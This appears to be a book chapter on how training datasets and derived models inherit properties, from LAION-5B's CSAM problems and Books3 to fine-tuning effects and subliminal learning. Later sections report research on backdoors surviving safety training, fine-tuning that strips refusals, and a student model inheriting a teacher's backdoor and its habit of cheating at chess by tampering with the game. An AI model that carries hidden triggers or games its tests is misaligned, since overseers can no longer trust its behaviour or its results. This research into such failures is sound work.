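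Common Crawl also has the advantage of adding new pages about once a month. A developer who needs a billion pages can start immediately instead of spending months on a crawler. That makes it hard to call its users locked in, but they inherit the archive's limits. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), an engineer rejects the common claim that it contains the entire web and says it holds only a very small share of all web addresses.

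Older copies of the web may also be getting more valuable. Between 2023 and 2024, many websites began to forbid AI crawlers, and these restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Developers who respect the restrictions can't collect those pages again, but anyone with an old copy of C4 still has them.

### How LAION selected 5.85 billion pictures

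*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION used Common Crawl to find pictures. LAION searched the archive for images with alt text, the short description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind users, and treated that text as a caption. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures. Each could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so together they would need four to six months to process about 50 billion pictures. LAION discarded pictures with captions shorter than five characters or files smaller than five kilobytes.

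To find out whether a caption described its picture, LAION used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a vector, u, and another that turns a text into a vector, v. OpenAI trained them together so that the vectors for a picture and its own caption would point in similar directions. The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

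similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

LAION discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. These limits are stricter than they look, because even good matches seldom score much above 0.3. About 90% of the pictures failed. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs included 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software couldn't identify. LAION published the links, captions and scores but not the pictures, so anyone who wanted to train on them had to download them again.

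This filter removed a lot of spam, but it also favoured whatever CLIP already recognised. Suppose a cook posts a photograph of a regional dish under its local name, and OpenAI's 400 million pictures included nothing like it. CLIP's vectors for the picture and the name would probably be dissimilar, so LAION would discard an accurate pair. A model trained on LAION-5B would then be less likely to learn the dish. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset takes on CLIP's flaws and biases this way, but they didn't measure how much.

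LAION's choice of CLIP model is a minor but clear case of path dependence. LAION began with a small version because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones. When they became available, LAION kept using the small one to apply the same standard to the whole collection, although Schuhmann and colleagues expected a larger version to produce a cleaner dataset.

### How CLIP shaped Stable Diffusion twice

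CLIP affected Stable Diffusion through both the training data and the model itself. It had helped determine which pictures Stable Diffusion was trained on for a given word, and version 1 also used the text encoder from a larger CLIP model to convert prompts into vectors. Anything rare in the data OpenAI used to train CLIP was at a disadvantage both times.

LAION also computed several of its labels from CLIP's vectors. One classifier estimated how likely a picture was to be sexually explicit, and another estimated how attractive it would look to people. Stable Diffusion's developers used the second to select pictures for the later stages of training.

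Stability AI replaced the text encoder in version 2 with OpenCLIP, which contains none of OpenAI's weights. But LAION had trained OpenCLIP on pictures it had selected with OpenAI's CLIP, so OpenAI's model still influenced version 2 through the data. A family tree of model weights wouldn't show this influence. The OpenCLIP models were also about as good as OpenAI's. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, the best one that Schuhmann and colleagues trained got 75.2% right, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

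### Thiel's search for abuse images

LAION knew that its dataset contained unpleasant material. Its classifier marked about 3% of the pictures, or roughly 175 million, as sexually explicit. Schuhmann and colleagues labelled these pictures instead of removing them, so that users could decide whether to include them. They strongly advised against using the dataset for anything but academic research, but Stable Diffusion's developers ignored this and trained on much of the explicit material.

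Google had been more careful with its first Imagen model, which it trained partly on an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. Imagen's developers audited the dataset and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google never released the model.

LAION relied on its own filters to screen out illegal images. In 2021 one of its lead engineers wrote in a public chat that LAION had tried to remove CSAM but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption in LAION-5B on Hugging Face, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) describes both episodes.

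In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) tried to find out how much child sexual abuse material had got through. Thiel was the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online harm. Because Thiel could not legally look at the images, the study ran the links that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may view such material, checked the matches.

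Fingerprints can only identify images that are already on a list. To find others, Thiel searched the dataset for images with CLIP vectors close to those of confirmed cases, and ran some of the rest through a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. The search produced 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

The real number was probably higher. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel guessed that it was two to five times the number found. Thiel said that about 30% of the links had stopped working by the time of the search, though the pictures behind them could still have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel also said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while compiling the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation from the start.

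The effect of these images on the models is less clear. A thousand pictures are about one in every 5.8 million, and a model can produce abuse imagery by combining what it has learned from legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Thiel therefore does not claim that the illegal images greatly increased this ability, but says they probably had some influence, particularly where the same victim's picture appeared many times. Friedrich and colleagues later found that even a fully filtered model produced unsafe pictures, which suggests that removing the illegal images alone would not have been enough.

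### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out. LAION (2023) stressed that it had distributed only links and had filtered them before release. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before the report's release, although the researchers had known about the links for weeks or even months.

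Thiel had begun the project hoping to get the illegal links deleted, but found that deleting them could make them easier to find. Sites such as Hugging Face keep a record of every change to a dataset, so if LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of them.

LAION's solution was to remove millions of other links at the same time. As LAION (2024) explains in its announcement of Re-LAION-5B that August, it compared the fingerprints in its own records with more than 16 million supplied by child-protection organisations. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had confirmed. It then released two versions:

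| Version | What LAION removed besides the matches | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Entries with an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption | about 65 million |
| Research-safe | Also most other adult material, with a cut-off of 0.45 | about 176 million |

Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion pairs, down from 5.85 billion, and the removals in the table explain only part of the drop. Researchers must state their affiliation before downloading it. People who still have the old dataset can delete every link missing from the new one without having to know which of those links were illegal.

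LAION's figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound only for images that its partner organisations already knew about and whose exact fingerprints matched. A resized copy, or an abuse image that nobody had reported, could still be in the dataset. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the figure a strict upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. But LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then.

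Thiel also wanted more than the removal of illegal links. Thiel told Hendrix that future versions of the dataset would need to leave out a whole type of content, such as adult material or pictures of children, because a model can combine the two. The research-safe version partly does this, but the other version keeps much of the adult material.

### Why the models stayed the same

None of this changed Stable Diffusion. A trained model doesn't look anything up in its dataset, and it works just as well if every copy of the dataset is gone. What it learned is in its weights, which training changed in a long series of small steps. In simplified form, each step is

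wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∇L(wₜ, xₜ)

where wₜ is the full set of weights before the step, xₜ is the picture or batch of pictures used in it, L measures the model's error, and η is the step size. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a picture used in one step also alters every step that follows. A developer who later wants to remove that picture's effect therefore can't just subtract its own step. The only sure method is to train again from the beginning without the picture. For the first Stable Diffusion, that would have meant repeating about 150,000 hours of computing on expensive graphics processors. Cheaper methods train the finished model to suppress certain content, but if the weights are open, other people can undo that training.

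Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where possible, unless their makers had added safeguards. There were probably thousands of such models. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm now came from the models rather than the dataset. Yet LAION withdrew the dataset within a day, while Runway left version 1.5 on its Hugging Face page until August 2024, by which time many others had copies.

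Regulators can sometimes require a company to delete models trained on improperly obtained data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. This works when a company has not released its models, but nobody can order thousands of unknown people to delete a file they downloaded.

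### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Research on face and person recognition shows what happens when creators withdraw a dataset without replacing it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied 946 papers connected with three datasets in this field. Two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, went offline in April 2019 after critics objected to how the creators had collected and shared the images. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs from the web, and DukeMTMC was surveillance footage of people on the Duke University campus.

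For both MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, Peng and colleagues examined about a fifth of the papers that cited the dataset or something made from it. In papers published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the samples were representative, the totals would be around 275 and 370. Some of these researchers had probably begun their work before the datasets were withdrawn, so the counts overstate how many chose the data afterwards. But Peng and colleagues could not find every dataset made from the originals, and they did not count use outside published research.

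Most of the continued use was of derived datasets. The original DukeMTMC tested whether software could follow people from one camera to another. Someone cropped the footage into pictures of individuals and published them as a separate test, which became much more popular than the original. Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original footage, but two derived datasets with its images were still online. Anyone comparing a new method with earlier ones would still have had to use one of these.

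MS-Celeb-1M survived in more places. Two archives still offered the original, and five derived datasets and 20 collections of models trained on it were also available. Its licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of 21 collections of trained models on GitHub kept that restriction, while the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. In online discussions, developers said they generally assumed that limits on a dataset did not apply to models trained on it.

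The creators also gave little explanation. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised unofficially for breaking the university's research-ethics rules. Microsoft's website had hosted the licence that banned redistribution, so taking the site down also removed the licence's official copy. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found that the field had no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset.

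LAION handled its withdrawal better in this respect. It gave a reason, told people to delete their copies, and eventually offered a replacement that worked for the same purposes. Even so, someone later uploaded what seemed to be the original LAION-5B to Hugging Face. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member yjernite recommended that the uploader update or remove it. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had warned that the spread of an open dataset is difficult to stop when no central authority hosts it.

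### Books3 and the limits of copyright claims

Copyright holders have had similar trouble. The Pile, which EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, combined Pile-CC with 21 other sources. One was Books3, about 197,000 books that a programmer had taken from a pirate site. Books3 made up roughly an eighth of The Pile. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on the whole dataset, and Meta used Books3 to train LLaMA.

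Books3 attracted little public attention until the summer of 2023, when the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other copyright holders, got the main site hosting it to take it down. The weights of LLaMA, which was trained on Books3, had leaked five months earlier. The takedown did not affect people who had already trained on the books, but it left anyone who wanted to study what LLaMA had learned from them with no legal way to get the data. A Hugging Face user then published a version of The Pile that left out Books3 and four other parts that raised copyright problems.

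Lawsuits have dealt more with money and files than with models. In June 2025 a US judge ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, mainly because they had not shown that its use of their books had harmed sales. Anthropic had also downloaded Books3, but its settlement that September concerned books from two other pirate libraries. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy those files, but did not have to retrain its models.

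News publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete their articles, with mixed results. PPC Land reports that in 2025 The Atlantic still found many New York Times articles in the archive, although the newspaper had asked for their removal in July 2023. A Times spokesperson said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of them. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) denied on Common Crawl's behalf that it had lied to publishers. Common Crawl did remove two million Dutch news articles at a rights group's request, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. American publishers sent Common Crawl a legal notice in 2026, Search Engine Land reports.

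Even a complete deletion would affect only future downloads. The articles would remain in C4, in every other dataset already made from the archive, and in the weights of models trained on those datasets.

### What replaced the old datasets

Performance and legal pressure have both affected which text datasets people use. Hugging Face released FineWeb in April 2024 to replace older datasets with better training text, and EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile in June 2025 to replace them with text that developers could use legally.

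FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To choose its filters, the team trained small models on different versions of the data and compared their scores. Models trained on FineWeb did better than models of the same size trained on C4 or The Pile. This gave developers a clear reason to switch, and switching added little work because they have to train each new model anyway. FineWeb-Edu, a more selective version, became a common choice for research and teaching, and Hugging Face used it for its own SmolLM models.

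FineWeb-Edu was also filtered using an earlier model, as LAION-5B was with CLIP. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate roughly 450,000 web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept only the pages that the classifier scored highly, which made up less than a tenth of FineWeb. Meta's models have since lost their lead, but Llama 3's ratings still affect what new models learn, including models that share none of its weights.

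The Common Pile contains about eight terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text from 30 sources. It includes web pages from Common Crawl only if they are openly licensed. Its makers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, called Comma, which performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 models of the same size. This showed that developers could have matched those models without pirated books. By 2025, though, using only public domain and openly licensed text meant giving up a lot of performance. Qwen 3, released that April, was far better than Comma, and Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, against at most 2 trillion for Comma.

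FineWeb appears to have been used much more widely, which suggests that performance mattered more than legal safety, although nobody has counted users of the two datasets in the same way. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all its training data, also took most of the text for its OLMo 2 models from DCLM, a rival selection of Common Crawl pages. Legal concerns can still change how developers use these datasets. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, drew on the FineWeb datasets but removed pages from sites that had barred AI crawlers since the pages were collected.

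Many leading developers of image generators no longer disclose what they train on. Black Forest Labs, for instance, has not published the data behind FLUX. Competition, copyright lawsuits and what happened to LAION all give companies reasons for this secrecy. Thiel told Hendrix that other image generators probably have similar material in their training data, and that the search was possible only because LAION had published its links. LAION has continued to publish, and now offers an audio collection and a video dataset of 13 million hours.

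## What a derivative inherits

An earlier model can influence later ones through its weights, or through text and pictures that other developers use as training data. A derivative starts as a copy of its base, so it inherits much more from that base than a model trained only on web pages chosen with Llama 3's help inherits from Llama 3.

Fine-tuning usually preserves a base model's knowledge and hidden faults but can weaken its refusals. Training on another model's output mainly passes on that model's style, and occasionally a trait that no one could find by reading the data.

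### Why fine-tuning changes a model only partly

Fine-tuning looks for a change Δ to the base's weights, w, that makes the answers in a new dataset more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as minimising

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; w + Δ)

where uᵢ is a user's message, aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give, and sᵢ is the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.

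Fine-tuning scores the model only on the new examples. If they are customer-service replies, nothing in the scoring rewards the model for remembering or forgetting the French Revolution. Most of what the base model learned survives because a few thousand examples and small training steps change little of it. A bias, such as portraying every nurse as a woman, survives in the same way unless the new examples bear on it. General weaknesses carry over too. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that base models that did well on one text dataset after fine-tuning tended to do well on others, and likewise for those that did badly.

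A planted flaw, or backdoor, is harder to remove. It changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, and people who don't know the trigger are unlikely to have training examples that include it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) showed that backdoors could survive further training meant to make a model safe.

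Ordinary safety tests can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests contained the backdoor's trigger. Someone who tested that model without knowing the trigger would see only the 4.2% rate.

### How much trained caution survives

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Most instruction datasets pair requests with helpful answers, so they contain almost no refusals.

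*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that refusals depend on a small part of the weight space, which training for a new task can overwrite. Other researchers dispute this because they could not cleanly separate changes that affect safety from those that affect ability. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related idea, that a model behaves safely only while its weights stay within a certain region around their original values, and that further training can move them outside it.

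In the best-known early experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and then gave it 330 harmful requests. After one pass through the data, 31.8% of its answers received the worst score on a five-point harmfulness scale. The original model's figure was 1.8% in a separate test with a different system prompt. Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca lowered the fine-tuned model's figure to 19.7%, but using 1,000 brought no further improvement. Training on deliberately harmful data instead of Alpaca raised the figure to 91.8%. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama 2 and Mistral models also became less safe after training on maths problems, film reviews or computer code.

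Newer results vary more. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four small Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then rarer. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had improved, and only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, was worse on average. Accuracy on the new task was usually highest at the end, so people would probably publish the later versions.

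*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Its aligned models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test before fine-tuning, but with more than half after training on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. This happened even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training. The experiment changed all the weights, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained only adapters, which may explain part of the difference.

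Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions. It then answered harmful requests with single letters, many of which an automatic judge labeled unsafe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models and found that the results shifted with the random seed for training and the amount of randomness in the answers. Seth and colleagues average seven benchmarks because models from the same family can look safe on one and unsafe on another.

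Published derivatives are just as uneven in safety, so a base's safety record is weak evidence about any particular derivative. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with their bases. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and MedGemma's result depended on its size. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face and found that many derivatives had kept some of their base's safety.

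### Why missing knowledge lasts longer

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, but it is unlikely to teach the model a subject, such as virology, that the original developer kept out of the training data. The model gains that knowledge only if someone supplies it, and ordinary fine-tuning data rarely includes it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered the data for some of the models so that these would learn as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents it judged harmless. The filtered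 models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject and about as well on unrelated questions.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied a method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject but leaves the knowledge in place. They then trained this model and the filtered models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as the maker of a harmless derivative might. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the dangerous subject than before. The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

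O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training for a determined group, but they think finding good material would be harder. The dataset they used for retraining and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This protection depends on such material staying scarce, because once a suitable dataset is published, anyone can reuse it at almost no cost.

The experiment has other limits. The models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a derivative connected to a search engine may get back what the filter removed. The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and tested mainly with multiple-choice questions on stand-in topics. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective.

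Filtering also seems to work poorly against simple tendencies, such as writing insults. Some models trained without toxic text were even easier to prompt into producing it than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model can assemble an insult from common words, while a weapon recipe depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. Their explanation also fits the unsafe pictures that fully filtered image models still produced. If it is right, a derivative reliably inherits gaps in its base model's knowledge only for specialised subjects, and only if the filter caught nearly everything.

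### Text from one model as training data for another

Alpaca, Stanford's LLaMA derivative, got its behaviour from a dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers. The researchers started from 175 human-written tasks, then used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate thousands more and answer them. Alpaca therefore inherited its weights from Meta and its way of answering from an OpenAI model.

Others soon did the same on a larger scale. Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative, learned from about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The UltraChat dataset contained around 1.5 million dialogues generated with ChatGPT, and Hugging Face used a filtered version to make its Zephyr model from Mistral 7B. ChatGPT's style thus spread to derivatives of both Meta's and Mistral's models. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them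 worked solutions from its R1 model. This taught models built on Alibaba's and Meta's weights to reason like R1.

A model trained on another model's outputs picks up that model's style more easily than its abilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged their outputs about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had improved little on tasks that the training data didn't cover. They had also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and wrote less toxic text than before. However, a dataset that includes only useful answers leaves out the original model's refusals.

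A model can also inherit another model's name. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained on ChatGPT's answers unintentionally, since the web was full of them by then.

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but researchers still use the Alpaca dataset, which was generated with it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that the vast majority of studies on fine-tuning and safety rely on Alpaca, which is partly why they included it in their own study. Much of what researchers know about the effects of harmless fine-tuning therefore comes from one set of short, general requests. Models trained on medical notes or maths may behave differently.

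### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, a reader could find the inherited style in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

"Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) shows that a model can inherit a preference from data that never mentions it. A teacher model, with a system prompt telling it to favour owls, continued lists of numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. A student with the same base model then trained on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. The preference did not pass on when teacher and student had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and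 a Qwen model.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let the shared base have weights w, and let the teacher's weights be w + d, where d is a small change that contains the trait. For a given input, a matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about Jd. If the student starts at w and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

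s = ηJᵀJd

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes:

s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Even a list of numbers moves the student toward the teacher if the teacher's answers to it differ from the base's. If the student starts from other weights, J is a different matrix and the result could be negative. The calculation covers only one small step and treats d as a whole, so it can't predict which traits a student will end up with.

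Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the two models need to have in common. They used small open models that differ in known ways, such as the random weights from which training began or the order of the training data. In each run, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured some animal. The table shows how often the student ended up more likely to name the animal than every student in a control group, and by how much its probability had typically risen in those runs:

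| Teacher and student | Runs above all controls | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Subliminal learning can occur without a shared base, but it is far weaker. Among the Pythia models, the strongest transfers between different models often came only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The owl instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction. A student can predict the teacher's numbers better by shifting its own activity in the same direction, but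 this works reliably only in the model the direction came from.

A shared base mattered much less when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just on finished text. The signal is less hidden in these probabilities because they include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left the names out, the effect shrank sharply. Anyone with an open-weight teacher can calculate these probabilities, but paid services usually reveal few or none.

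Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it faded at high ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the test with a learning rate suited to each rank. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one whose weights had all been trained on the same 25,800 lists. More data strengthened the effect, and Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model without LoRA. So LoRA amplifies the effect but isn't necessary for it. Many people make derivatives with LoRA because it needs little compute, so the amplified case is common.

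Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. One of their student models named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model named it 8.9% of the time.

A fondness for owls does no harm, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on more serious traits between models with the same base:

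- A teacher that had learned to count letters in a text answered 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions. Training on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.
- A teacher with a backdoor replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on its numbers, a student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with men's names.
- A teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game passed the tendency on through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

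The backdoor result matters most for derivatives, because someone could read every line of the dataset and find neither names nor French. Someone who fine-tunes a Qwen model on answers from another Qwen derivative may meet the shared-base condition without thinking about it. DeepSeek's Qwen students did not meet it, because their teacher, R1, has a different base. In all these experiments, however, the researchers chose the trait and trained the student on little else. The results show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

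A similar effect can cross between model families. Draganov and colleagues used teacher models with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to answer ordinary instructions, and removed every answer that seemed to show it. Student models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in the wording, so the effect is probably closer to ordinary imitation.

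### Shared mistakes

If many models descend from a few bases and learn from the same teachers, they may also fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines pairs of models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 well-known models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance on questions with three wrong options. Across 349 open-weight models, on questions with more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

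Closely related models agree most often. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which also processes images, and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models. Shared mistakes might therefore help uncover undeclared ancestry, though they can't prove it.

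Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes agreement more likely. For two open-weight models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different designs, they predict 39.8% agreement. Coming from the same company adds 6.6 percentage points, and having the same design adds 7.6. If both models are two standard deviations more accurate than average, that adds 14.6 points, slightly more than a shared company and design together. Among the 71 well-known models, a shared company adds only 2.2 points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in both models adds 13.5.

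These estimates don't isolate the effect of inherited weights. Two models can have the same design but separately trained weights, as Llama and Yi do. Models from one company may also share training data. And better models may agree partly because some of the questions they still miss are misleading or have a mistake in the answer key. If two models both give the correct answer to a question with a faulty key, the test counts it as a shared error.

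Other measurements are even harder to interpret. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall skill would explain. The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small Llama model. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern remained, which came partly from two pairs of nearly identical models.

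*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests shared web data and similar training as causes. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen and two forecasters guess independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors will still have a correlation of

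0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.8

where the first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. Correlations this high are therefore no evidence of a common origin unless unrelated forecasters, such as people, score much lower on the same questions.

Models also resemble each other on tasks that have no right answer. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's.

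Shared ancestry clearly increases agreement between models, but it can't fully explain it, because models from competing companies also agree far more often than they would by chance. Nobody has yet separated the effects of shared web text, shared teachers and rising accuracy. One way to separate them would be to compare the wrong answers of models that differ in only one respect, like the ones Tang and colleagues used.

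Using several models offers less protection against any one model's mistakes than it seems to. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but others may have been rejected 20 times because the models made the same mistake.

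Inherited faults also affect safety testing, because developers often use one model to grade another. A grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same design. Someone who checks a Qwen derivative with another Qwen model may therefore miss faults that both inherited.

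## Which safety practices spread and which fade

A derivative model inherits the weights of its base model automatically, but many precautions are not in the weights. A licence, a description of the training data, an output filter or a safe file format reaches the derivative only if a person or program passes it on.

One would expect safety practices to spread if they are built into shared tools and to fade if each developer must repeat them. Suppose everyone who makes a derivative model has to copy a notice by hand. If nine in ten do, 59% of models still have the notice after five generations (0.9⁵). If only half do, 3% still have it. A shared tool that carries out the practice for everyone avoids these losses. The evidence mostly fits this expectation, but a default in a popular tool achieves little if users dislike it.

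### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues used their records of 1.86 million models to study what derivatives keep from their parent models. Uploaders to Hugging Face attach short metadata tags to each model, including one that names its parent and another that gives its licence. They used the parent tags to link models, then compared the tags of parent and child to see what changed.

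In 14.98% of 320,065 links, or about 48,000, the child model had a different licence from its parent. For each pair of licences, Laufer and colleagues checked which direction of change was more common. The best order they found for the 20 most common licences fitted 132 of 140 of these directions, or 94%. The best order would fit at least half even if the changes were random. Licences that restrict use, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, are mostly near the start of the order, which means that changes away from them are generally more common than changes to them.

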